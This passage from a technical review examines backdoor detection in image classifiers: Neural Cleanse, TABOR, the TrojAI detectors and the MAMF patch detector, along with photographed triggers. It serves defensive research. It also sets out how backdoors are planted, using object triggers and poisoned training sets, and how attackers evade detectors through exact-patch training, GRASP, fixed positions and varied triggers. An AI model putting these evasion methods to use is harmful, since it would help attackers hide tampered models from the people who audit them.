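After ten searches, the defender has ten mask sizes and must decide whether the smallest is abnormal. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. If n_t is the mask size for class t, the anomaly index is

$$a_t = \frac{\lvert n_t - \mathrm{median}(n) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

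The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here is a calculation with ten invented mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size (invented) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 65 | 4.38 |
| B | 62 | 18 | 1.21 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 0.67 |
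| D | 74 | 6 | 0.40 |
| E | 78 | 2 | 0.13 |
| F | 82 | 2 | 0.13 |
| G | 86 | 6 | 0.40 |
| H | 90 | 10 | 0.67 |
| I | 95 | 15 | 1.01 |
| J | 108 | 28 | 1.89 |

The median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so one unit of the index is about 14.8 pixels. The defender flags class A. Class J's index is close to 2, but its mask is unusually large, which is not a sign of a backdoor. The cut-off is about 50 pixels, so the defender would flag a solid mask of 7 by 7 pixels, which is just below it, but not one of 8 by 8.

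Using medians keeps a backdoored class's small mask from inflating the measure of spread and making the class look less unusual. The standard deviation of these ten sizes is 25, mostly because of class A, which would then lie only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. But a median is a fair baseline only if most classes are clean. On a road-sign network with 43 classes, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than eight classes each had their own backdoor, even though every attacked class still had a smaller mask than any clean one.

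The cut-off of 2 also stays the same however many classes the network has. If mask sizes in a clean network were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would fall below the cut-off. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten classes and 63% with 43. None of the clean networks in the original tests reached 2, including one with 2,622 classes, so real mask sizes seem to have a shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. But in an attacked face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the detector flagged 23 clean classes along with the true target.

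### How large the trigger may be

All six attacked networks in the original tests had an anomaly index above 3. In four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner covering about 1% of the picture. The other two came from an earlier attack, in which the attackers design the trigger to excite particular units inside the network. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the picture.

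Wang and colleagues chose the white square partly because it does not occur naturally in the pictures, so it is not an object trigger.

The recovered masks were smaller than the triggers. For handwritten digits, the trigger had 16 pixels and the mask had a size of 12. For photographs of celebrities, the trigger had 576 pixels and the mask had a size of 171. For the 7% square, the trigger had 3,481 pixels, while the mask had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. As with the faint chessboards, the trigger's size was only an upper limit on the mask's size.

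A large object can have a small mask, but the masks did grow with the trigger. In road sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for the ten classes of digits and 39% for the 1,283 classes of faces. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of classes. With more classes, a clean class needs a larger mask to make the model assign it pictures from all the others, so a backdoor's mask can be larger and still be unusually small by comparison.

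### Bullet holes, a rainbow and sunglasses

Three of the object triggers that Xiang and colleagues built illustrate the assumption behind treating a small mask as the sign of a backdoor. They put bullet holes on house numbers to make classifiers read a 3 as an 8, a rainbow behind aeroplanes to have them classified as birds, and sunglasses on Barack Obama to have him identified as Cristiano Ronaldo. All three attacks succeeded on more than 90% of test pictures.

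The sum of the mask's values does not depend on where the covered pixels are, so nine scattered bullet holes of four pixels each count as much as one block of 36 pixels. It is less clear how many holes are needed to trigger the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues cropped the pattern to 36% of its size around the centre, the attack success rate fell from 91.4% to 20.7%. This crop may have removed most of the holes, so an optimised mask of the same size could do better.

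The rainbow trigger is large. When cropped to 64% of its size, it still worked on 96.0% of pictures, but at 36% it worked on only 29.1%. A mask could leave out part of the rainbow, but perhaps not enough to look abnormally small. Whether it looks small also depends on the size of the masks for the clean classes. If a bird's head fits into fewer pixels than the useful part of the rainbow, the search may draw a bird's head instead, as it could on a clean network.

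The search can still work with one mask for all pictures, even though the tennis ball lay in a different place in each poisoned photograph, because a network that responds to the ball anywhere also responds to it at the mask's position. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case with nine identical white squares, one at each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre, all leading to the same class. One run of the search recovered one of the nine squares, which is enough to identify the target class. They needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.

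Sunglasses are a less favourable case because in the training pictures they always sit over the eyes. The network may respond to them only there, and the position of faces varies between photographs, so a single mask would have to be large enough to reach the eyes in most of them. Cropping the sunglasses to 64% of their size also reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 40.0%, so the mask can leave out little of them.

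Neural Cleanse missed all three attacks and found only two of the nine in the comparison, those with the butterfly and tennis ball triggers. The triggers' shapes may not have caused these failures, because each attack had only one source class, while the search assumes that every class except the target is a source.

### More penalties and fewer objects

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept the joint search for picture and mask but changed what it penalises. To see where the search went wrong, they first trained one clean and one poisoned road-sign classifier, ran the search without any penalty, and examined the patterns that were not the attacker's trigger. Some were huge, some were scattered specks, and others were compact but covered the content of the sign. The search also found the real trigger, but with unnecessary pixels around it.

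They added a penalty for each of these faults. The size penalty applies to the mask and to any colour the pattern has outside it. The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

For a solid mask, s(m) is the length of the border between covered and uncovered pixels. A 6 by 6 square has a border of 24 in the middle of the picture but only 12 in a corner, because the edge of the picture doesn't count. Nine separate bullet holes of 2 by 2 pixels cover the same 36 pixels but have a total border of 72, six times that of the corner square. With this term, TABOR favors compact shapes, which Neural Cleanse does not.

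TABOR penalises a patch that blocks the main object by blanking out the masked region and checking whether the network still predicts the true class. It trims unnecessary pixels by running the network on the patch alone, on an otherwise empty picture, and checking whether it predicts the target class t. The six weights on these penalties start small, and the procedure raises them while the patch still causes enough pictures to be misclassified and lowers them when it doesn't.

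The final decision again uses the median absolute deviation, but on a score that combines all these properties:

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert F \rVert_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)} - \log a_{\mathrm{att}} - \log a_{\mathrm{crop}} - \log a_{\mathrm{exp}}$$

F marks the pixels of the recovered trigger in a picture d pixels wide. The three rates are the share of pictures that the network labels as t because of the patch, the share that it labels correctly when the patch region is blanked out, and its accuracy when given only the most important features of the patched pictures. A low score suggests a backdoor. Because the score uses logarithms, halving any of the three rates raises it as much as doubling the trigger's area.

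This penalises sunglasses, because if the network recognises only half of the faces without the eye region, the sunglasses score as though they were twice as large. The rainbow is penalised for its size and the bullet holes for being scattered. Guo and colleagues limit their method to geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of a picture, because they say a trigger in the middle might hide something important and affect how a person reads the image. Their introductory example is a sticky note on a stop sign, and such a note need not be in a corner. A small note that leaves the lettering visible might still pass the blocking test, so the penalties are somewhat more permissive than the stated scope.

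Within that scope, Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly detected whether a network had a backdoor in every setting, although it typically flagged some clean classes as well. They also report that Neural Cleanse almost completely failed when they varied the trigger's size, shape and position. This is hard to reconcile with the original Neural Cleanse tests, since both teams put white squares of overlapping sizes in the bottom right corner of the same road-sign pictures. The difference is more likely to come from the training or the search settings than from the trigger. Guo and colleagues' main results include only one clean network for each of the two data sets, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

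The proportion of the trigger that TABOR recovered depended heavily on the trigger's shape. On ImageNet photographs, the recovered masks covered on average 53% of the area of black squares but only 13% of the area of Firefox logos. Most of each logo mask usually lay on the logo, so the search had found a fragment of the trigger. A fragment may be enough to detect the backdoor, but an analyst would learn little from it about what the object was.

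### Polygons and filters in TrojAI

TrojAI tested trigger inversion on far more networks. Reese and colleagues list 6,479 image classifiers for its five detection rounds, and about half of all the programme's networks contained backdoors. For the early rounds, the evaluators pasted an artificial traffic sign onto a background such as a street photograph and added a coloured polygon, either in the background or on the sign, where it might pass for a sticker. They later gave the polygons textures to make them harder to reconstruct.

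Some triggers worked only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might have an effect only on the lower left of the sign, or only if it was red. To tie a trigger to one source class, the evaluators also put it on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels, so the network learned to ignore it there. If a trigger depends on position, the defender's mask has to be in the right place, so the defender loses the freedom to place it elsewhere, which helped with the tennis ball.

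The colour filters violate the assumption that the mask is small, and Reese and colleagues note that they are difficult for the many inversion methods that look for compact patches. *FeatureRE*, one of the methods they describe, therefore also constrains the search inside the network, where the features produced by a trigger lie in a separate region from ordinary features. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy across several data sets and attacks, including attacks that change the image's style.

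*UNICORN* searches for the pattern, the mask and a transformation of the picture at the same time. For instance, the transformation might turn pixels into frequencies, so that a trigger spread over the whole picture amounts to replacing a few values. The triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of pictures on average, but this figure doesn't measure how often the method distinguishes attacked networks from clean ones.

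False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because of the shortcuts that clean networks learn. *Ex-Ray* tries to filter out false alarms after the search. Given two classes, it finds the smallest set of internal units such that swapping their values between pictures of the two classes makes the network classify each as the other. These units represent the ordinary difference between the classes. If a recovered trigger acts mainly through the same units, *Ex-Ray* treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. The check should help with the bird's head, which is a real feature of birds, but an attacker could try to evade it by choosing an object that resembles the target class.

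The programme's clearest scores for visible patches come from object detection, a related task in which the network also draws a box around each object. *ODSCAN* restricts the mask to a polygon whose corners the search can move, so it doesn't need a size penalty to rule out sprawling masks. On 594 networks from two rounds, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked network above a random clean one, was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13. The restriction suits the programme's polygon triggers, so these scores are weaker evidence of how well the method would detect a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses.

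Even with the right shape, patches for clean networks were hard to tell apart from those for attacked networks. Some patches fooled clean networks more than half the time, while the triggers that *ODSCAN* recovered from attacked networks often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. *ODSCAN* therefore bases its final decision on the success rate and the network's confidence in the bounding boxes, not on the size of the mask.

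Attackers can also make the search harder. Some train the network to react only to the exact patch, so the smaller or approximate versions that Neural Cleanse relies on have no effect. Another attack, *GRASP*, changes how quickly the network's output varies around pictures with the trigger. The backdoor still works, but a gradient-based search no longer finds it.

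## Misclassification achieved on a small patch

Neural Cleanse sets the share of pictures that must change class and searches for the smallest mask that achieves it. With the detector that Xiang and colleagues built for objects such as tennis balls, the defender instead chooses a small square of the picture and searches for the pattern inside it that moves the largest share of one class's pictures to another class. This share is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction (MAMF). If some class pair has a high MAMF even on small squares, the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor.

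Once the square is fixed, the defender has to find only its colours, not the mask's shape, and needs no weight λ to trade size against misclassification. But the defender must choose the square's position and size without knowing anything about the attacker's object. The method therefore relies on two properties of object triggers. Spatial invariance means that the trigger works anywhere in the image, so the square can go anywhere. Robustness means that an altered or incomplete trigger still works, so the square can be smaller than the object.

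### Nine attacks with everyday objects

Xiang and colleagues tested both properties, and then the detector, on nine attacks, each with one source class. They also trained a clean counterpart for each attacked network. The attacks cover five data sets and five network designs. Two of the data sets are new here: CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, and PubFig, which has photographs of public figures.

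| Trigger | Source → target | Data set | Network | Poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | cat → dog | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 150 |
| Butterfly | deer → horse | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 150 |
| Rainbow | aeroplane → bird | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 150 |
| Bug and butterfly | frog → bird | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 150 |
| Gas tank | truck → car | CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 150 |
| Marmot | road → bed | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 100 |
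| Tennis ball | chihuahua → Abyssinian | Oxford-IIIT pets | AlexNet | 50 |
| Bullet holes | 3 → 8 | SVHN | ConvNet | 500 |
| Sunglasses | Obama → Ronaldo | PubFig | VGG-16 | 40 |

Clean accuracy would not have revealed any of these attacks. The largest drop relative to the clean twin was 1.2 percentage points, for the butterfly, and six of the nine attacked networks were slightly more accurate than their twins.

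### Evidence for spatial invariance

In the poisoned training pictures, the objects appeared in places that a person had judged plausible. In the test pictures, Xiang and colleagues placed eight of the nine objects at random, and the attack success rates ranged from 84.0% (tennis ball) to 99.3% (bug). The rainbow worked on 96.4% of pictures, although in training it had always been in the sky. The networks had evidently learned the objects rather than their positions.

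The sunglasses are the exception, because a person placed them on the faces in the test pictures too. Their 93.3% success rate is therefore not evidence of spatial invariance. The rate also comes from very few pictures. The test set has 495 photographs of 33 people, or about 15 per person, and 14 out of 15 is 93.3%.

*Explainability Matters* (2021) describes chest radiograph classifiers with backdoors triggered by a small black patch. The attack success rate was at least 96.3% even when the patch was placed randomly during training.

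These rates are averages over many positions, but the defender's square stays in the top left corner of every picture. A trigger could work almost everywhere and still fail in the corners. Xiang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection of the butterfly attack with the square in each of the other three corners. Each time, the attacked network's MAMF was far above that of its clean twin.

### Evidence for robustness

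To test robustness, Xiang and colleagues altered the trigger before pasting it into the test pictures, either by adding random Gaussian noise to its pixels or by cropping it around its centre. They give the noise variances as 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their text but as 0.01, 0.25 and 1 beside the results. The table here assumes that the first list contains standard deviations, which would make the two lists agree. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

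| Trigger | Unaltered | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Cropped to 64% | Cropped to 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 99.3 | 85.2 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Butterfly | 98.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 26.3 |
| Rainbow | 96.4 | 62.4 | 46.9 | 23.6 | 96.0 | 29.1 |
| Bug and butterfly | 98.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Gas tank | 97.9 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 32.0 | 91.4 | 46.0 |
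| Marmot | 92.0 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Tennis ball | 84.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Bullet holes | 91.4 | 91.3 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 20.7 |
| Sunglasses | 93.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |

The strongest noise has a standard deviation of 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this noise pushes more than 60% of them to 0 or 1. Six of the nine triggers still worked on more than half of the pictures with this noise.

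Xiang and colleagues conclude that most of the attacks remain strong. This is fair for the lightest noise and the milder crop, but with the trigger cropped to 36%, only four of the nine attacks exceeded a 50% success rate. The noise results lack a comparison with patches of pure noise. Noise slightly raised the success rate of the marmot and of the bug with the butterfly, so those networks may be responding partly to the noise rather than the remaining object.

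However, cropping is a stricter test than necessary for the detector, because a crop keeps only the centre of the object, while the defender can search for the most effective pattern of the same size. For the bullet holes, the smaller crop worked on only 20.7% of pictures, but the defender's optimised squares averaged about 80% or more.

The optimised pattern does not have to look like any part of the trigger. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search for patches of 2 by 2 pixels, run from 50 different starting points on each of ten attacked networks. Only some of the patches that worked resembled the attacker's, and in one network they formed five distinct groups. A backdoor that responds to several different patterns is easier to detect, but the pattern the defender finds may reveal little about the trigger object.

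### From a square to an alarm

For each class pair, the defender works through the following steps.

1. Choose the widths of the squares. They run from 0.08 to 0.22 of the picture's width, which for a picture 32 pixels wide means 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels.
2. Put a square of the first width in the top left corner of every clean picture of the source class that the network classifies correctly.
3. Use the weights to adjust the colours in the square, the same for all pictures, so that the network's probability for the target class rises.
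4. After 100 passes through the pictures, stop and count the share that the network assigns to the target class. This is the MAMF for that width.
5. Repeat the search for the other widths and average the results.

In symbols, let D_s be the pictures from step 2, M_w the mask for a square of width w, and v the pattern inside it. Step 3 solves

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{x \in D_s} p\big(t \mid x \odot (1-M_w) + v \odot M_w\big)$$

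and with the resulting pattern v*, the MAMF is

$$\rho_{st}(w) = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x \odot (1-M_w) + v^{*} \odot M_w) = t\big]$$

The defender optimises a probability, as in the search for small perturbations, because a count of misclassifications does not change smoothly. The MAMF is therefore only the highest share this search finds, despite its name, and a better search might find a higher one.

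With L widths, the defender raises an alarm if the highest average over all class pairs exceeds a threshold θ:

$$\rho^{*} = \max_{(s,t)}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{w}\rho_{st}(w) \ >\ \theta$$

The pair with the highest average is the defender's estimate of the source and target classes.

This example uses invented values for two ten-class networks, one attacked and one clean. The defender has run 450 searches on each network, covering all 90 pairs, and the table shows the pair with the highest average for each.

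| Width of square | Share of the picture | Attacked network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 0.9% | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 4 pixels | 1.6% | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 5 pixels | 2.4% | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 6 pixels | 3.5% | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 7 pixels | 4.8% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the defender raises an alarm only for the attacked network. On the largest square alone, the attacked network would have scored 0.98 and the clean network 0.71, so both would have set off the alarm. Averaging favours pairs that already do well on the smallest squares, which have little room for anything except a backdoor trigger.

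The squares must be smaller than the objects the classifier normally recognises, or the search could produce a bird in an aeroplane picture. They must also be large enough to hold some useful feature of the trigger. Xiang and colleagues used the range from 0.08 to 0.22 for all nine attacks. They suggest that a defender could instead set the upper limit for each data set at the width where, for example, half of the class pairs reach a MAMF of 0.4. They also argue that a trigger that needs much larger squares would probably look out of place in the scene.

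The earlier detectors make their final decision by comparing each class or class pair with the others in the same network, which is difficult when there are few classes. The MAMF test instead compares one number with a fixed threshold, so it can work as well with six breeds of pet as with a hundred classes. But the defender needs to know the right threshold in advance.

### Results on eighteen networks

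Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the nine attacked networks from their nine clean counterparts. In every attacked network, the pair with the highest average was the attacker's pair. The method also detected three more attacks that used all nine other classes as sources.

Neural Cleanse, which assumes that every class except the target is a source class, detected only the butterfly and tennis ball triggers. Xiang and colleagues attribute these detections to collateral damage, in which a trigger also causes misclassification of images from classes the attacker did not choose.

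The MAMF detector had more clean pictures per class than Neural Cleanse in seven of the nine attacks, with 200 against 100 in six of them and 50 against 10 on CIFAR-100. This probably had little effect on the outcome, because Neural Cleanse pools the pictures of all the other classes. With ten classes, each of its searches had 900 pictures, while each MAMF search had 200. The mismatch between Neural Cleanse's assumption and the attacks better explains the outcome. The results therefore show an advantage against attacks with one source class, not against object triggers in general.

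The third method in the comparison, Fine-Pruning, is meant to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. It assumes that some of the network's internal units serve only the backdoor and are mostly inactive on clean pictures, so it deletes the least active units first. The attack success rate did not fall before clean accuracy did in seven of the nine networks, the exceptions being those with the gas tank and bullet-hole triggers. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review from the same research group, argues that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to reserve separate units for a backdoor, which would explain this result.

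Surprisingly, a square in the top left corner was enough to expose the sunglasses backdoor, even though the glasses were always on a face in training. This may be because Xiang and colleagues trained the network with randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the pictures, which changed where the glasses appeared. They did the same for the marmot and the tennis ball.

### How much eighteen networks can show

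A detector could score perfectly on nine clean networks and still have a fairly high error rate. One that gave false alarms on 28% of clean networks would have a 5% chance of giving none in nine. The same calculation applies to missed attacks. More than half of the networks were also trained on a single data set, CIFAR-10.

Xiang and colleagues found the range from 0.6 to 0.8 on the same eighteen networks on which they report success, and did not test a fixed threshold on new ones. A defender who has only one network, and no clean counterpart, cannot check whether the range applies to it. Two years later, three of the four researchers made this point about detection thresholds in general. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) argue that the right threshold can depend on the data and the attack, and that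 tuning it on clean classifiers is generally infeasible for such a defender. One problem they describe is that the mask sizes of Neural Cleanse are larger in larger pictures. The MAMF avoids this because it is a share between 0 and 1 and the squares grow with the picture, but it still depends on other conditions, including how many clean pictures the defender has.

When the defender has few pictures, the search can find a pattern fitted to those particular pictures, and the defender then scores it on the same ones. For the celebrity photographs, the defender had nine pictures per person, while the largest square, 56 by 56 pixels, had 9,408 colour values to adjust. The clean network's MAMF rose quickly to 1.0 as the square grew, and its average across square sizes stayed low only because of the smaller squares.

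For the bug attack, Xiang and colleagues varied the number of clean pictures per class from 5 to 200. With more than ten, the attacked and clean networks had clearly different MAMFs. With fewer, the clean network's MAMF also approached 1.0 quickly. They recommend a lower threshold for a defender who has too few pictures, but the defender would need a higher one to avoid false alarms, because clean networks score higher in that case. Keeping some pictures aside to score the finished pattern would also help, although it would leave even fewer for the search.

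There appears to be no independent replication. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* includes another run on the tennis ball attack with the same training, attack and detector settings, and the gap was again large. This adds at most one attacked and one clean network to the evidence. The same review reports that the group's detector for imperceptible triggers correctly classified all 25 attacked and 25 clean networks in a test. There is less evidence for the detector of object triggers, and all of it comes from objects that the experimenters pasted into digital pictures.

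### Patches that fool clean networks

The detector also depends on small squares failing to cause misclassification in clean networks, and work on adversarial patches gives some reason to doubt this. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises against a trained network, without poisoning its training data. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced patches that make an ordinary classifier output a chosen class almost regardless of what else is in the scene. If a small enough patch can do this, a high MAMF is no longer a sign of a backdoor.

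The published patch sizes are close to the sizes of the detector's squares. According to *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018), the original patches had to cover at least 10% of the picture to succeed 90% of the time, which is about twice the area of the detector's largest square. But LaVAN, another patch attack, succeeded 74.1% of the time with a patch that covered about 2%. A square of that area has a relative width of 0.14, near the middle of the detector's range, and LaVAN's success rate is within the range of thresholds that worked for the nine attacks.

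The defender's search is also easier than the attacker's in one respect. LaVAN's patch had to work on pictures from all classes, while the defender's patch only has to make the network mistake pictures of one class for another, and the defender can report the best result across all pairs of classes. A clean network like the one LaVAN attacked might therefore score above 0.74 at that width.

The number of pixels may explain why the clean networks in the nine experiments scored lower. The largest square in a CIFAR-10 picture has 147 colour values. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a square of the same relative width has about 7,200, which gives the search far more freedom. Xiang and colleagues left out ImageNet, the usual data set of larger photographs, because the networks' accuracy on it was fairly low. They suggested setting the maximum width separately for each data set but did not do so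 in the experiments. This might solve the problem, since the squares would be smaller wherever small patches already work.

Later work reports the same confusion in trigger inversion more generally. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025) argues that searches over pixels often find adversarial noise instead of a real trigger, which causes false alarms on clean networks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that classes that look alike add to the risk.

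### A butterfly in a fixed corner

Spatial invariance depends on how the attacker prepares the training pictures. To show this, Xiang and colleagues repeated the butterfly attack with the butterfly in the bottom left corner of every poisoned picture. They then tested the network on four groups of 1,000 deer pictures.

| Position of the butterfly in the test pictures | Assigned to "horse" |
|---|---|
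| The same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One pixel higher | 47.8% |
| One pixel further right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

When the butterfly's position varied during training, the attack had a 98.0% success rate with the butterfly at random positions. If the position is fixed during training, the network learns it along with the butterfly, so precisely that a shift of one pixel can defeat the attack.

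Two other papers report that fixed triggers are sensitive to position. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), moving the trigger by two or three pixels reduced the success rate from 100% to below 50%. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) describes the same effect for a 3-by-3-pixel square.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that fixing the position weakens the attack. This is clearly right for an attacker who has to hold an object in front of a camera, because nobody can place a butterfly with one-pixel accuracy. But an attacker who uploads picture files can paste the butterfly into exactly the right corner every time, and the relevant figure for that attacker is 99.7%. All the test pictures in the nine attacks were digital edits of this kind, so fixing the position weakens the attack only in a physical setting that these experiments did not test.

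A digital attacker does face some obstacles. If the system crops or resizes pictures before classifying them, the butterfly may shift by a pixel or two. Random crops and flips during training also keep the butterfly from staying in one corner. This kind of training is common, but the butterfly attack and the others on CIFAR-10 did not use it. Someone inspecting the training data may also notice a butterfly more easily if it is in the same corner of 150 pictures.

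The fixed butterfly is also a problem for the detector, because the detector's square is in the top left corner and the network responds to a butterfly in the bottom left. Xiang and colleagues report no detection test on this network, so it is unknown whether the detector would notice the attack. The principle behind the method suggests that it would not, unless the search found some other pattern that works in the top left. Their test with squares in all four corners does not answer the question, because it used the network that responds to a butterfly anywhere.

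A defender could repeat the search in many places. Covering a 32 by 32 pixel picture with 7 by 7 pixel squares takes 25 positions, so the work would grow about 25-fold, and a clean network would have more chances to exceed the threshold. Even then, a square might contain only part of the butterfly. An attacker could also move the trigger by a few pixels around one corner during training. The backdoor would then probably still work if the trigger shifted slightly at test time, but not respond to a square on the other side of the picture.

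Triggers with a fixed position are common in backdoor research. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and Xu, 2023) lists the sizes and positions of the triggers in published patch attacks, and many of these triggers stay in one corner. Neural Cleanse has an advantage against them if the attacker used most classes as sources, because its mask can move to wherever the trigger works. The MAMF detector can find an attack with a single source class, but it relies on a trigger that works in many places.

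### Two detectors in parallel

Xiang and colleagues designed the MAMF test for visible objects only. They propose running it alongside their earlier detector for imperceptible triggers and raising an alarm if either test does. In the preprint, they claim the two together help to detect "all evasive backdoors" after training. The abstract of the journal version, *Detecting scene-plausible perceptible backdoors in trained dnns* (*Neural Computation*, 2021), changes this to "most evasive backdoors of interest".

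A sepia filter over the whole photograph is neither a small perturbation nor an object that fits into a square. A half-transparent object may also escape both tests, because it can be too strong to count as a small perturbation and the MAMF search tries only solid squares. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) criticises detectors that assume a small trigger shared by all pictures, because real triggers vary in size, position and transparency.

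The version of the perturbation search that works inside the network, after its first layer, had already detected a trigger that replaces a patch in one place. It might also detect the fixed butterfly, though nobody appears to have tried this.

An alarm from either detector counts, so their false alarms add up. If each gave false alarms on 5% of clean networks and their errors were independent, the pair would give them on almost 10%. Measured figures exist for a later pair that follows the same plan, described by Xiang and colleagues in 2022. One detector searches for small perturbations and the other for patches. The patch detector uses the joint search for picture and mask from Neural Cleanse instead of the MAMF.

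A new measure, expected transferability, replaces the comparison of sizes. For one clean picture, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that changes its label and counts how many other pictures of the class change label with the same pattern. The defender repeats this from new random starting points until no further pictures are affected, then does the same for every other clean picture. If on average more than half of the other pictures change label, the defender raises an alarm. The threshold of one half comes from a mathematical argument about how patterns transfer between pictures, so the defender does not need a set of known networks to set it.

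In tests with two classes and 20 clean pictures per class, the patch version detected 103 of 105 patch attacks and identified all the target classes. The perturbation version detected 136 of 145 attacks with added patterns. On 145 clean networks, the patch version gave 14 false alarms and the perturbation version gave none, so a defender who ran both would have wrongly rejected 9.7% of them. On two-class versions of CIFAR-10, the defender would have wrongly rejected 6 of 45 clean networks.

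These numbers do not measure the MAMF, but they suggest that patches are the harder of the two trigger types to detect. The patches in these tests also stayed in one place within each attack, which suits a search with a movable mask better than one with a fixed square. *UMD* (2023), a later detector that examines each class pair separately, also searches for the smallest mask that moves 90% of the source pictures to the target class, so it measures size, as earlier detectors did.

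Object triggers that vary in appearance could be harder for both approaches. In each of the nine attacks, the attacker pasted the same picture of the object every time. Liu (2022) considers varied triggers, such as butterflies of different kinds, and reports that Neural Cleanse and two other scanners reached an accuracy of only 0.5 to 0.7 on a group of difficult backdoors that included large and varied triggers. A network that has learned to respond to butterflies in general might be easier to trigger, because more patterns would work, or it might need features too large to fit in a square that covers less than 5% of the picture.

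## Triggers photographed in the real world

In the nine attacks by Xiang and colleagues, the attacker pasted one picture of an object into many image files. An attacker can also put a real object in front of the camera. The light, viewing angle and distance then change from photograph to photograph, and a hand or a strand of hair may hide part of the object. In the formula for replacing pixels, the picture of the object v then varies as well as the mask m. A real object can also cast a shadow outside its mask.

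Trigger inversion searches for a single v that works on all pictures. The attacker never used one here, but the search can still work if some fixed pattern sets off the backdoor, and a network that recognises sunglasses in any light may well respond to one drawn pair. The assumption that this pattern is unusually small is more doubtful. A network trained on varied photographs has to rely on features that remain recognisable when the light and angle change, such as the overall shape, and these may take up more pixels than a fragment of a pasted picture.

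*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods such as Neural Cleanse easily recognise a trigger that looks the same in every poisoned picture. The paper's attack makes the trigger object look different in each picture, without anyone having to photograph it. A large language model picks an object that suits the data set, such as a red flower, an image generator draws it into each picture, and a vision-language model checks the result. A real red flower can then set off the backdoor in a classifier trained on these pictures.

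### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested photographed triggers on face recognition. They took 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of them and one of seven trigger objects in the rest. For each attack, they labelled photographs of people wearing one of the objects as the same target person, and made these photographs a quarter of the training data. They adjusted the last layers of networks that already recognised faces, and repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target.

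| Object | Success on VGG-16 | Success on DenseNet | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Even clean networks assigned about 10% of these pictures to the target, presumably because a tenth of them showed the target person. With the dot stickers, clean accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on DenseNet and from 99% to 90% on ResNet-50, although the paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible.

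The earrings failed because of their position. When the team digitally moved them to the middle of the face and retrained VGG-16, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck lowered their rates to 81% and 72%. Face recognition networks mostly use the face itself, so a defender has less reason to expect a trigger to work in every part of the picture. This is a concern for the MAMF detector, whose square is in a corner, although it did detect the one sunglasses backdoor it was tested on.

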